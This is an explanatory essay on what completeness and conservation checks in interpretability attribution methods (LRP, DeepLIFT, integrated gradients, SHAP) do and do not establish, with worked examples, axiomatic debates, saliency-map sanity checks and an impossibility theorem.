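# What an interpretability tool's internal consistency checks do and do not show

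## What an accounting identity is and what a check on it can show

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Its tools take a model and an input and return an explanation, such as a score for each word of a prompt or a diagram of the internal parts that produced the output. There is rarely a known correct explanation to compare this with, because people build the tools when they don't know how the model works. But many tools come with an equation that their outputs should satisfy. For example, the word scores should add up to the model's output, or the parts in the diagram should reproduce most of the model's performance. When developers report that the equation holds, how much evidence this provides for the explanation depends on the equation and on what it means for the explanation to be true.

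### Models, attributions and interventions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each of its layers takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines the entries according to the weights, and passes a new vector to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. A network with random weights runs the same way, but its outputs are useless. The vector that a model computes at a given layer and position is called an activation.

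Most language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps they follow for readers without a technical background. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the other layers work on each position separately.

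Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

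An attribution is a set of numbers that divides an output among the inputs or among internal parts. Most methods divide a difference and not the raw output. They compare the output f(x) for the actual input x with the output f(x′) for a reference input x′, the baseline, which might be a black image or a row of zeros. An attribution has the property of completeness if its scores satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′),

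where φᵢ is the score of the i-th input.

An intervention, by contrast, is an experiment in which the researcher changes a value inside the model, lets the rest of the computation run, and looks at the result. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Paris answer in this context, but if it stays "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts was somewhere else. Ablation is an intervention that removes a part's output or replaces it with something uninformative.

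### Three kinds of identity

An accounting identity for an interpretability tool is an equation that relates the tool's outputs to a quantity in the model. Checking that the equation holds does not show whether the tool's explanation is true of the model.

The name comes from bookkeeping. Bookkeepers enter every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, and then draw up a trial balance to check that total debits equal total credits. According to an accounting course from Lumen Learning, the books can still be wrong when the totals agree, for example because someone posted a debit to the wrong account or forgot to record a $100 payment. *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, from the syllabus of the English exam board AQA, also lists "compensating" errors, which are separate mistakes that cancel out.

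Some identities in interpretability are exact by algebra. The outputs of a transformer's layers and the token vector sum to the residual stream because the architecture computes the stream by adding them. Completeness is exact in the same sense for integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that completeness is mathematically proven for the method, so it doesn't depend on which data or network someone applies it to. The scores therefore add up just as well for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

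Other identities hold only approximately, and training makes the approximation close. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that developers train to rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. The rebuilt vector isn't mathematically guaranteed to match the original, so a close match shows that training succeeded, and the distance between the two measures what the tool has lost. But developers train the tool on roughly the same quantity that they then check.

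The remaining identities are recovered shares. A researcher proposes a circuit (a subset of the model's parts and connections said to carry out a task), ablates everything outside it, and measures how much of the full model's performance remains. If the full model's logit for the right answer is 4 higher than its logit for a wrong one, and the difference is 3.6 with the circuit alone, the share is 90%. This is only loosely an equation, with 100% as a target. But because the share comes from an intervention, it bears on causes in a way that a sum does not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a test supports a claim about the effect of the chosen ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet single out one location in the model.

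### One equation and many explanations

Suppose a model with three inputs returns 10, and returns 0 for the baseline. One tool divides the 10 as (7, 2, 1), a second as (0, 0, 10) and a third as (100, −95, 5). All three pass the check because each list adds up to 10. But they differ on which input mattered most, and on whether the second input raised the output slightly, had no effect or lowered it a lot.

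The check cannot separate them because it is a single equation in three unknowns. For any values of two of the scores, some value of the third gives the required total. One equation on n scores leaves n − 1 of them free, so for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 999 scores are undetermined. Repeating the check on more prompts does not determine the scores either, because each new prompt adds n new scores along with its one equation. With m prompts of n tokens each, m(n − 1) scores remain free.

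An intervention can rule out wrong explanations that have the correct sum. Suppose the model is f = 7a + 2b + c, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 10 to 3. This rules out two of the three explanations, because the output would have stayed at 10 if (0, 0, 10) were right and fallen to −90 if (100, −95, 5) were right.

That model is unusually simple because each input acts on its own. Suppose instead that the model is f = 10ab, again with every input at 1. Setting either a or b to zero reduces the output from 10 to 0, so the effects of removal are 10, 10 and 0, which add up to 20. A tool that reported these effects accurately would fail the check. Integrated gradients returns (5, 5, 0), which passes, but anyone who used those scores to predict the effects of removal would be wrong about both a and b. No list of three numbers can sum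 to 10 and also match the removal effects. When inputs interact, therefore, a designer has to choose between completeness and predicting the effects of single removals.

Designers of attribution methods usually add further requirements until only one method is left, but they add different ones. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, observe that two popular complete methods are each the unique solution to their own set of requirements, and they doubt that any of the requirements are "absolute necessities". Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each depends on its own assumptions. That seems right for the scores alone, but not once a user draws a definite conclusion from them, such as what will happen when a is removed, because an experiment can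 then show the conclusion to be false.

The general term for this problem is identifiability, which is whether a criterion singles out one explanation or admits several incompatible ones. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal a difference, however carefully one does it, but bringing a magnet near them will. Likewise, computing the sums more precisely won't distinguish between explanations that all satisfy the identity.

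### What users want to know

People who rely on an interpretability tool may want assurance on any of five claims, and it helps to keep them apart:

- The code is right. The program computed the numbers that the method's definition prescribes.
- Nothing was left out. The listed parts account for the whole of the output.
- The parts named are causes. Changing one of them changes the output in the way the explanation implies.
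- The model really uses these parts. They are how it reaches its answer in ordinary operation, and not units that the tool's designers imposed on it or a side route that opened up during the experiment.
- The explanation carries over. A user can predict from it what the model will do on inputs that played no part in building it.

A correct sum is good evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the second. Even then, it confirms only the total. In the model f = 7a + 2b + c, the division (0, 0, 10) omits the contributions of a and b, but the total is still correct because the missing amount has been added to c's share.

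The third and fourth claims are easy to confuse. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. If researchers overwrite an activation and the model starts to refuse, they have shown that intervening at that point changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that the model normally refuses by this mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) note that putting a foreign activation into a model may switch on an otherwise dormant parallel pathway, so the part being tested can cause a behavior in the experiment even if it doesn't in normal use.

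On the fifth claim, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models and without strong extra assumptions, using common complete attributions to predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs is not guaranteed to beat random guessing.

Lin and Liu object that researchers often offer a passed check as support for a causal claim. They examined ten interpretability papers, and none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating such assumptions, and another three did so in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the habit is in the field. Their logical point does not depend on the count. An explanation can be consistent with the model and with itself even if the mechanism it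 describes only correlates with the real cause.

The five claims probably all need qualification. Mucsányi and colleagues define soundness as the degree to which an attribution identifies the true causes of a prediction, and argue that no explanation much simpler than the network itself can be perfectly sound. The realistic standard is whether an explanation is accurate enough for a stated use.

### Why a failure can be more informative than a pass

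The value of a check depends on how often a wrong explanation would pass it. In terms of probability, passing multiplies the odds that an explanation is correct by

P(pass, given that it is correct) ÷ P(pass, given that it is wrong).

If an identity is exact by algebra and the code works, the check will pass whether or not the interpretation is correct, so a pass doesn't change the odds that it is. A mismatch larger than the error from rounding or numerical approximation proves that something is wrong with the code or the list of parts. The size of the mismatch may help locate the fault. In bookkeeping, a difference divisible by 9 may come from two swapped digits, such as 573 for 753. If a programmer adds up the outputs of a transformer's layers but leaves out the original token vector, the total will be short by exactly that vector.

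This holds only for tools whose definition guarantees the identity. The values in a plain gradient, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, need not sum to the output, so a mismatch there doesn't indicate a fault. The accurate removal effects in the f = 10ab example fail the check for a similar reason.

Trained reconstructions and recovered shares don't pass automatically, so a pass can provide some evidence. Researchers can investigate how much with a random control, in which they replace learned parts of the tool, or of the model, with random ones and run the check again. If the real tool always passes and the random version passes one time in twenty, a pass is 20 times as likely with the real tool. If the random version also passes every time, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't help tell the two apart. Joshi and colleagues cite an example of this second outcome involving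 automatically written descriptions of a model's features. Researchers score these descriptions by how well they predict when each feature is active, and the descriptions scored highly even on random structure.

These considerations lead to four questions about any identity that a tool satisfies:

- How much freedom does the equation leave? Counting the numbers that the tool reports, and the equations that constrain them, gives a first answer. Constructing a rival explanation that passes equally well gives a better one.
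- Where does the remainder go? Developers can report a gap openly, or they can add it back as an error term, the difference between the true value and the tool's approximation. With the error term included the sum is exact by construction, and the informative figure is the size of the term.
- Does a random control pass? If it does, the pass is no evidence that the tool has picked up anything the model learned.
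- Can a user predict interventions from the explanation? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler description whose purpose is to answer a chosen set of causal queries about the system. On that view developers have to say which queries they mean, and then run the experiments to see whether the answers are right.

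## 2015 to 2017: attribution scores that must sum to the output

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers published four attribution methods whose scores must sum to the model's output or to its change from a baseline: layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and SHAP. The designers wanted this property because the simplest score for an input, its gradient, can be zero even when the input affected the output.

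### Inputs with a zero gradient

In a linear model, the gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input) are the model's coefficients, and multiplying each one by its input's value gives a sensible breakdown of the output. Neural networks are not linear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a network that has only one input:

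f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. For the input x = 2 and the baseline 0, the output has changed by 1, and only x can have changed it. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0.

Removing inputs one at a time can miss their combined effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input example equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs at 1. The output is 1, and setting either input to 0 leaves it at 1 because the other input is enough on its own. The gradients and the removal effects are therefore both (0, 0), although the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1. Requiring the scores to sum to 1 rules out both methods' results, since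 each sums to 0.

### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. The total must be the same at every layer. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ divides it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢₖ to neuron k, it receives

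Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ ÷ Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

These fractions add up to 1, so no relevance disappears. For example, if a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 back to the first input and 2 to the second.

Bach and colleagues warn that a decomposition can conserve relevance without being unique or meaningful. Suppose a linear classifier adds 3 for one input and −2 for another, for an output of 1. A rule that divides the output in proportion to absolute size assigns 0.6 and 0.4. These scores sum to the output, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Conservation also doesn't guarantee a solution to the zero-gradient problem. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the original LRP rules, without their modifications for numerical stability, match the gradient times the input up to a scaling factor.

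DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, works with differences. The user chooses a reference input, which is the same thing as a baseline, and runs the network on both the reference and the actual input. Each neuron then has a difference Δ between its two activations. The contributions to a neuron t must satisfy what the paper calls summation-to-delta:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt.

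An earlier preprint, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), stated this property. To compute the contributions, DeepLIFT gives each connection a multiplier, the contribution divided by the input's difference. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do under the chain rule. For a ReLU, the basic "Rescale" rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. In the two-input example, the value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, and each input gets a score of 1/2.

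The paper offers a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. Both rules satisfy summation-to-delta, but they can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with a reference of zeros, Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller input, while RevealCancel gives half to each. Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on simulated DNA, using a network trained to detect, among other things, whether a sequence contained two particular short patterns, so both patterns mattered by construction. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally missed the relevance of one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

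A user also has to decide which output the scores should sum to. Suppose a model adds x₁ and x₂ and converts the total to a probability with a sigmoid. If the reference inputs are both zero, the reference probability is 0.5. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises to almost 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase, about 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each input gets only about 0.25, so the score of x₁ halves even though its value has doubled. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to compute scores for the logit, which here is x₁ + x₂.

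### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but measured it along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the straight line between the two points and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Completeness follows in two steps. Write γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′) for the point that lies a fraction t of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

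d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 turns the left side into f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side into the sum of the IGᵢ. This is the gradient theorem for line integrals, which holds for curved paths as well as straight ones.

In the one-input example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

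For the completeness theorem, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample in analysis, climbs from 0 to 1 while its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so the scores would sum to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under the stronger condition that the function's steepness is bounded, which common networks satisfy. The gradient must also exist almost everywhere along the path. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal there.

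### SHAP and the efficiency axiom

SHAP's requirement that the scores sum to the output comes from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members, and one of its axioms, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the total. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that efficiency and completeness are two names for the same property. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it local accuracy.

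In SHAP the players are the n input features. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the values of the features in the set S are known. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The weights have a simple meaning. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in some order, and crediting each with the change in the expected output when it appears. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all n! orders. In any single order the changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first, so the averages do too:

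φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f].

The average output E[f] takes the place of the baseline output.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness gives absent features a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, the feature's score must not fall. Before the theorem applies, someone must choose how to compute v(S), the model's output given only the features in S, because most models can't run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee approximate v(S) by assuming that the features are independent, and sometimes also that the model is linear.

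### Three complete answers for one product

Many different sets of attribution scores can satisfy completeness, as the function f = x₁x₂ shows. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁.

- On the straight path from (0, 0), both gradients rise steadily from 0 to 1, with an average of 1/2. The scores are (1/2, 1/2).
- On a path from (0, 0) that moves x₁ first, x₂ is still 0 while x₁ changes, so x₁ earns nothing. Then x₂ moves while x₁ is 1 and earns everything. The scores are (0, 1).
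- From the baseline (0, 1), where the output is also 0, only x₁ has to move. The scores are (1, 0).

All three lists sum to 1, and all three computations are correct. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the choice of path geometrically. In a unit square, with a path drawn from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1, but a suitable curve can divide the square in any proportion.

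### The argument for a single method

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to remove this freedom with further axioms, because they had no empirical test they trusted. A common test is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the model's output drops. But the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. The researchers found that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

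In this argument, completeness is a check that the accounting is comprehensive. It matters most when people use the output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. The other main requirements are also hard to object to:

- Dummy: an input that the function does not depend on scores zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the weighted sum of theirs.
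- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores.

DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance because they can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two such networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, both output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule returns (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Both pairs sum to 1, so both satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients returns (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the user wants to know, since someone asking how a network reaches its answer may want scores that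 depend on its internal steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. If both claims are correct, the axioms fully determine the scores once the user has chosen a baseline.

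Neither part held as stated. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced the fault in the part about path methods to a theorem that the 2017 paper had borrowed from economics. The theorem is about sharing the cost of a project, where more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative. The theorem allows only averages of paths that never reverse, but without those restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For example, take the product x₁x₂ and a path that goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1), and then once around the square through (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) back to (1, 1). The scores are (2, −1), which sum to 1, but x₂ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. No average of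 paths without reversals could produce these scores. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the same problem invalidated uniqueness claims in two papers from 2020.

Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim that only the straight-line path from baseline to input preserves symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so they built a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in others. This method also preserves symmetry, but they called it artificial and saw no reason to prefer it to the straight line.

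Later work repaired the claims by adding axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues introduced non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the function never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. At least for smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average scores over paths that never reverse. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved that several sets of axioms single out the straight path, which integrated gradients uses. For example, integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path without reversals, preserves symmetry, and gives the same scores when an input changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another result replaces symmetry with proportionality,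 which requires scores to be proportional to the inputs' values when the output depends only on their sum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors sharing a return than for most models.

Sarpong and Commey accept that these results strengthen the case for integrated gradients, but object that each one assumes the class of methods and the path. The objection about the path seems too strong, because some of the theorems cover every method that compares an input with a baseline, and the straight-line path is their conclusion. But people still choose the axioms, and those behind SHAP lead to different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

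Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree because they use different values of the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue for integrated gradients using functions such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. At (1, 1), integrated gradients assigns 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, while the Shapley value assigns half to each, which they find naive. But this function equals x₁x₂ whenever each input is 0 or 1, and the consistency axiom depends only on the function's values at those inputs, so it requires the same scores for both functions. If intermediate values never occur in practice, that requirement is sensible and the exponent of 100 is irrelevant. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method.

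These theorems do not determine which baseline to use. In the product example, symmetry rules out the scores (0, 1) from the path that moves x₁ first, but the scores (1, 0) from the baseline (0, 1) satisfy every axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. But Lundstrom and colleagues note that a black pixel then scores zero because it matches the baseline, even if the model used it to recognise a blackbird. The limits set by the 2022 impossibility theorem also apply even with a good baseline.

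### What the gap does measure

Completeness works well for a narrower purpose, which is checking numerical accuracy. A computer usually can't evaluate the integral in integrated gradients exactly, so it adds up gradients at a finite number of points. The exact scores would sum to the change in output, so any gap comes from the approximation or a bug. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, and they recommend that developers check the sum and add steps if it is off. Their translation model was more strongly nonlinear and needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

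In the one-input example, 5 equally spaced points between 0 and 2 fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the rest, so the estimated score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, which leaves a gap of 0.2. The estimate is 0.96 with 25 points and 0.99 with 101.

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, has this check built in. According to its *Integrated Gradients* reference page, it uses 50 steps by default and can return a "convergence delta", the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output. In Captum's tutorial, the method gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first of the two equivalent networks above, with a delta of about 0.00001.

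Captum's documentation describes the delta as a possible proxy for the correctness of the approximation, which is the right scope, but the delta can still miss errors that cancel. For example, subtracting one copy of the one-input function from another, with both inputs at 2, gives true scores of 1 and −1. With 5 points, the estimates are 0.8 and −0.8, so each is off by 20%, but the delta is zero. The delta also can't reveal a poor baseline. Captum uses zeros if the user doesn't supply a baseline, and the scores can sum to the change in output from that baseline even if zeros make no sense for the data.

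For some estimators, the gap gives no information about numerical error. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values, fits a linear regression to the model's outputs for different sets of features. The regression constrains the scores to sum to the correct total, so they add up however few sets the program samples. A user who wants to know the sampling error has to measure it another way, for instance by repeating the run with new samples.

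### Missing relevance in transformers

Conservation has also helped researchers find parts of a network that a method left out. LRP's rules have to cover every kind of component, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the MLP blocks, the layers that process each position separately. LRP remains in use for language models, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) still treats conservation as LRP's central property.

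In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) showed that earlier methods also omitted the relevance of a token's position. Attention on its own ignores token order, so transformers need a separate signal for position. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the start. The relevance assigned to this sum belongs partly to the token and partly to its position, but earlier methods reported only the token's part. Bakish and colleagues proved that the reported scores then violate conservation, and they wrote new rules that also assign relevance to position. Many recent models, including Llama, add position information at every attention layer, and for those the new method collects positional relevance layer by layer.

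The missing part mattered when Bakish and colleagues tested the scores by masking or restoring tokens in order of relevance and tracking the model's answers. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, the new method scored 0.377 on their main measure, compared with 0.365 for AttnLRP, the leading earlier version, and 0.374 for positional relevance alone. The gain over AttnLRP was smaller on next-token prediction, from 0.559 to 0.562. With image models, the new method did better than AttnLRP by about 4 points on average when the researchers masked the least relevant regions first, but slightly worse in half of the comparisons when they masked the most relevant regions first.

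Restoring conservation doesn't seem to account for the whole improvement. The final scores keep only positive contributions, so they no longer sum to the output. In a test on film reviews with Llama 2 7B, the full new method scored 0.796, and AttnLRP, the method it was meant to correct, scored 0.779. When Bakish and colleagues switched off the step that collects positive positional relevance separately at each layer, the new method's score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

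## 2018 to 2026: what complete attributions fail to tell

The scores in a complete attribution add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. People who use these scores often want to know whether a heatmap reflects anything the model learned, or whether raising one input feature would raise the output. Since 2018, researchers have tested complete methods on such questions and have often been unable to answer them from the scores, even though the scores added up correctly.

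### Randomisation tests of saliency maps

Saliency maps are attributions for images, usually displayed as heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot be explaining what the model learned.

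The maps from plain gradients changed substantially, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a coarser one.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible whatever the gradient is. If the image is a white digit on black and the baseline is black, every background pixel scores zero for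 any network. A completeness check can't detect this, because completeness holds for the random network too.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images can decide whether a method passes these tests. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. They built tasks in which the maps should differ, including one that paired photographs so that only one of the two objects determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed. They concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

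Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores almost perfectly on these checks, because two unrelated noise maps never resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, and those pixels should score near zero both before and after randomization. They also note that integrated gradients passes when the comparison uses signed scores. An unchanged map is therefore a reason for suspicion, but the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods.

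### Two functions with the same score

Even a method that responds to the model's weights can leave out what a user wants to know. Take two models with a single input:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires x to have a score of 1 in each case, since x is the only input variable. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. Reading the score of 1 as "raising x raises the output" is therefore correct for f but not for g.

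The score correctly measures how much the output changed as the input went from 0 to 1. It contains no information about the slope at 1. Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the way, but they add up to the same total for both functions.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, generalizes this kind of example to every attribution method that has two properties for every model f, input x and baseline distribution μ. A single baseline is the case in which μ puts all its weight on one point.

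- Complete: φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is a random draw from μ.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of one-variable functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then input j gets the same score as it would get in the model fⱼ alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Together, the properties determine the scores of any additive model:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

The theorem also needs two conditions. If the user asks how the model behaves when xⱼ moves by up to δ in either direction, the baseline distribution must put some weight outside that interval, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also include, for any behaviour the user asks about, models that behave that way inside the interval and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks meet this second condition at moderate sizes, because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

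Under these conditions, any local behaviour can occur with any score. For example, if the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the model f falls as 2 − x between 0.9 and 1.1, then f(1) = 1 and the score is 1 − f(0). The score is 100 if f follows a straight line from 1.1 at x = 0.9 down to −99 at x = 0, and −100 if the line goes up to 101 instead. The same construction works for a model that rises near 1. If there are other inputs, the model's output can be independent of them, and they then score zero.

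Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model rises near x, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees all the scores and applies some rule, which may include tossing a coin, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the description. The theorem is that, for any rule,

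specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The construction gives a rising model and a falling model with identical scores, so the rule rejects with the same probability p in both cases. It is right about the rising model with probability 1 − p and about the falling one with probability p, and these add up to 1. A coin toss reaches the same total without using the scores (1/2 + 1/2), as does always rejecting (0 + 1), so no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

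### Recourse and spurious features

Two common uses of attributions depend on the model's local behaviour. One is recourse, where a person refused a loan wants to know which change would help. The theorem shows that a positive score does not guarantee that raising an input raises the output. The other is spotting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect a diagnosis. The theorem also shows that an input with a score of zero may still affect the output.

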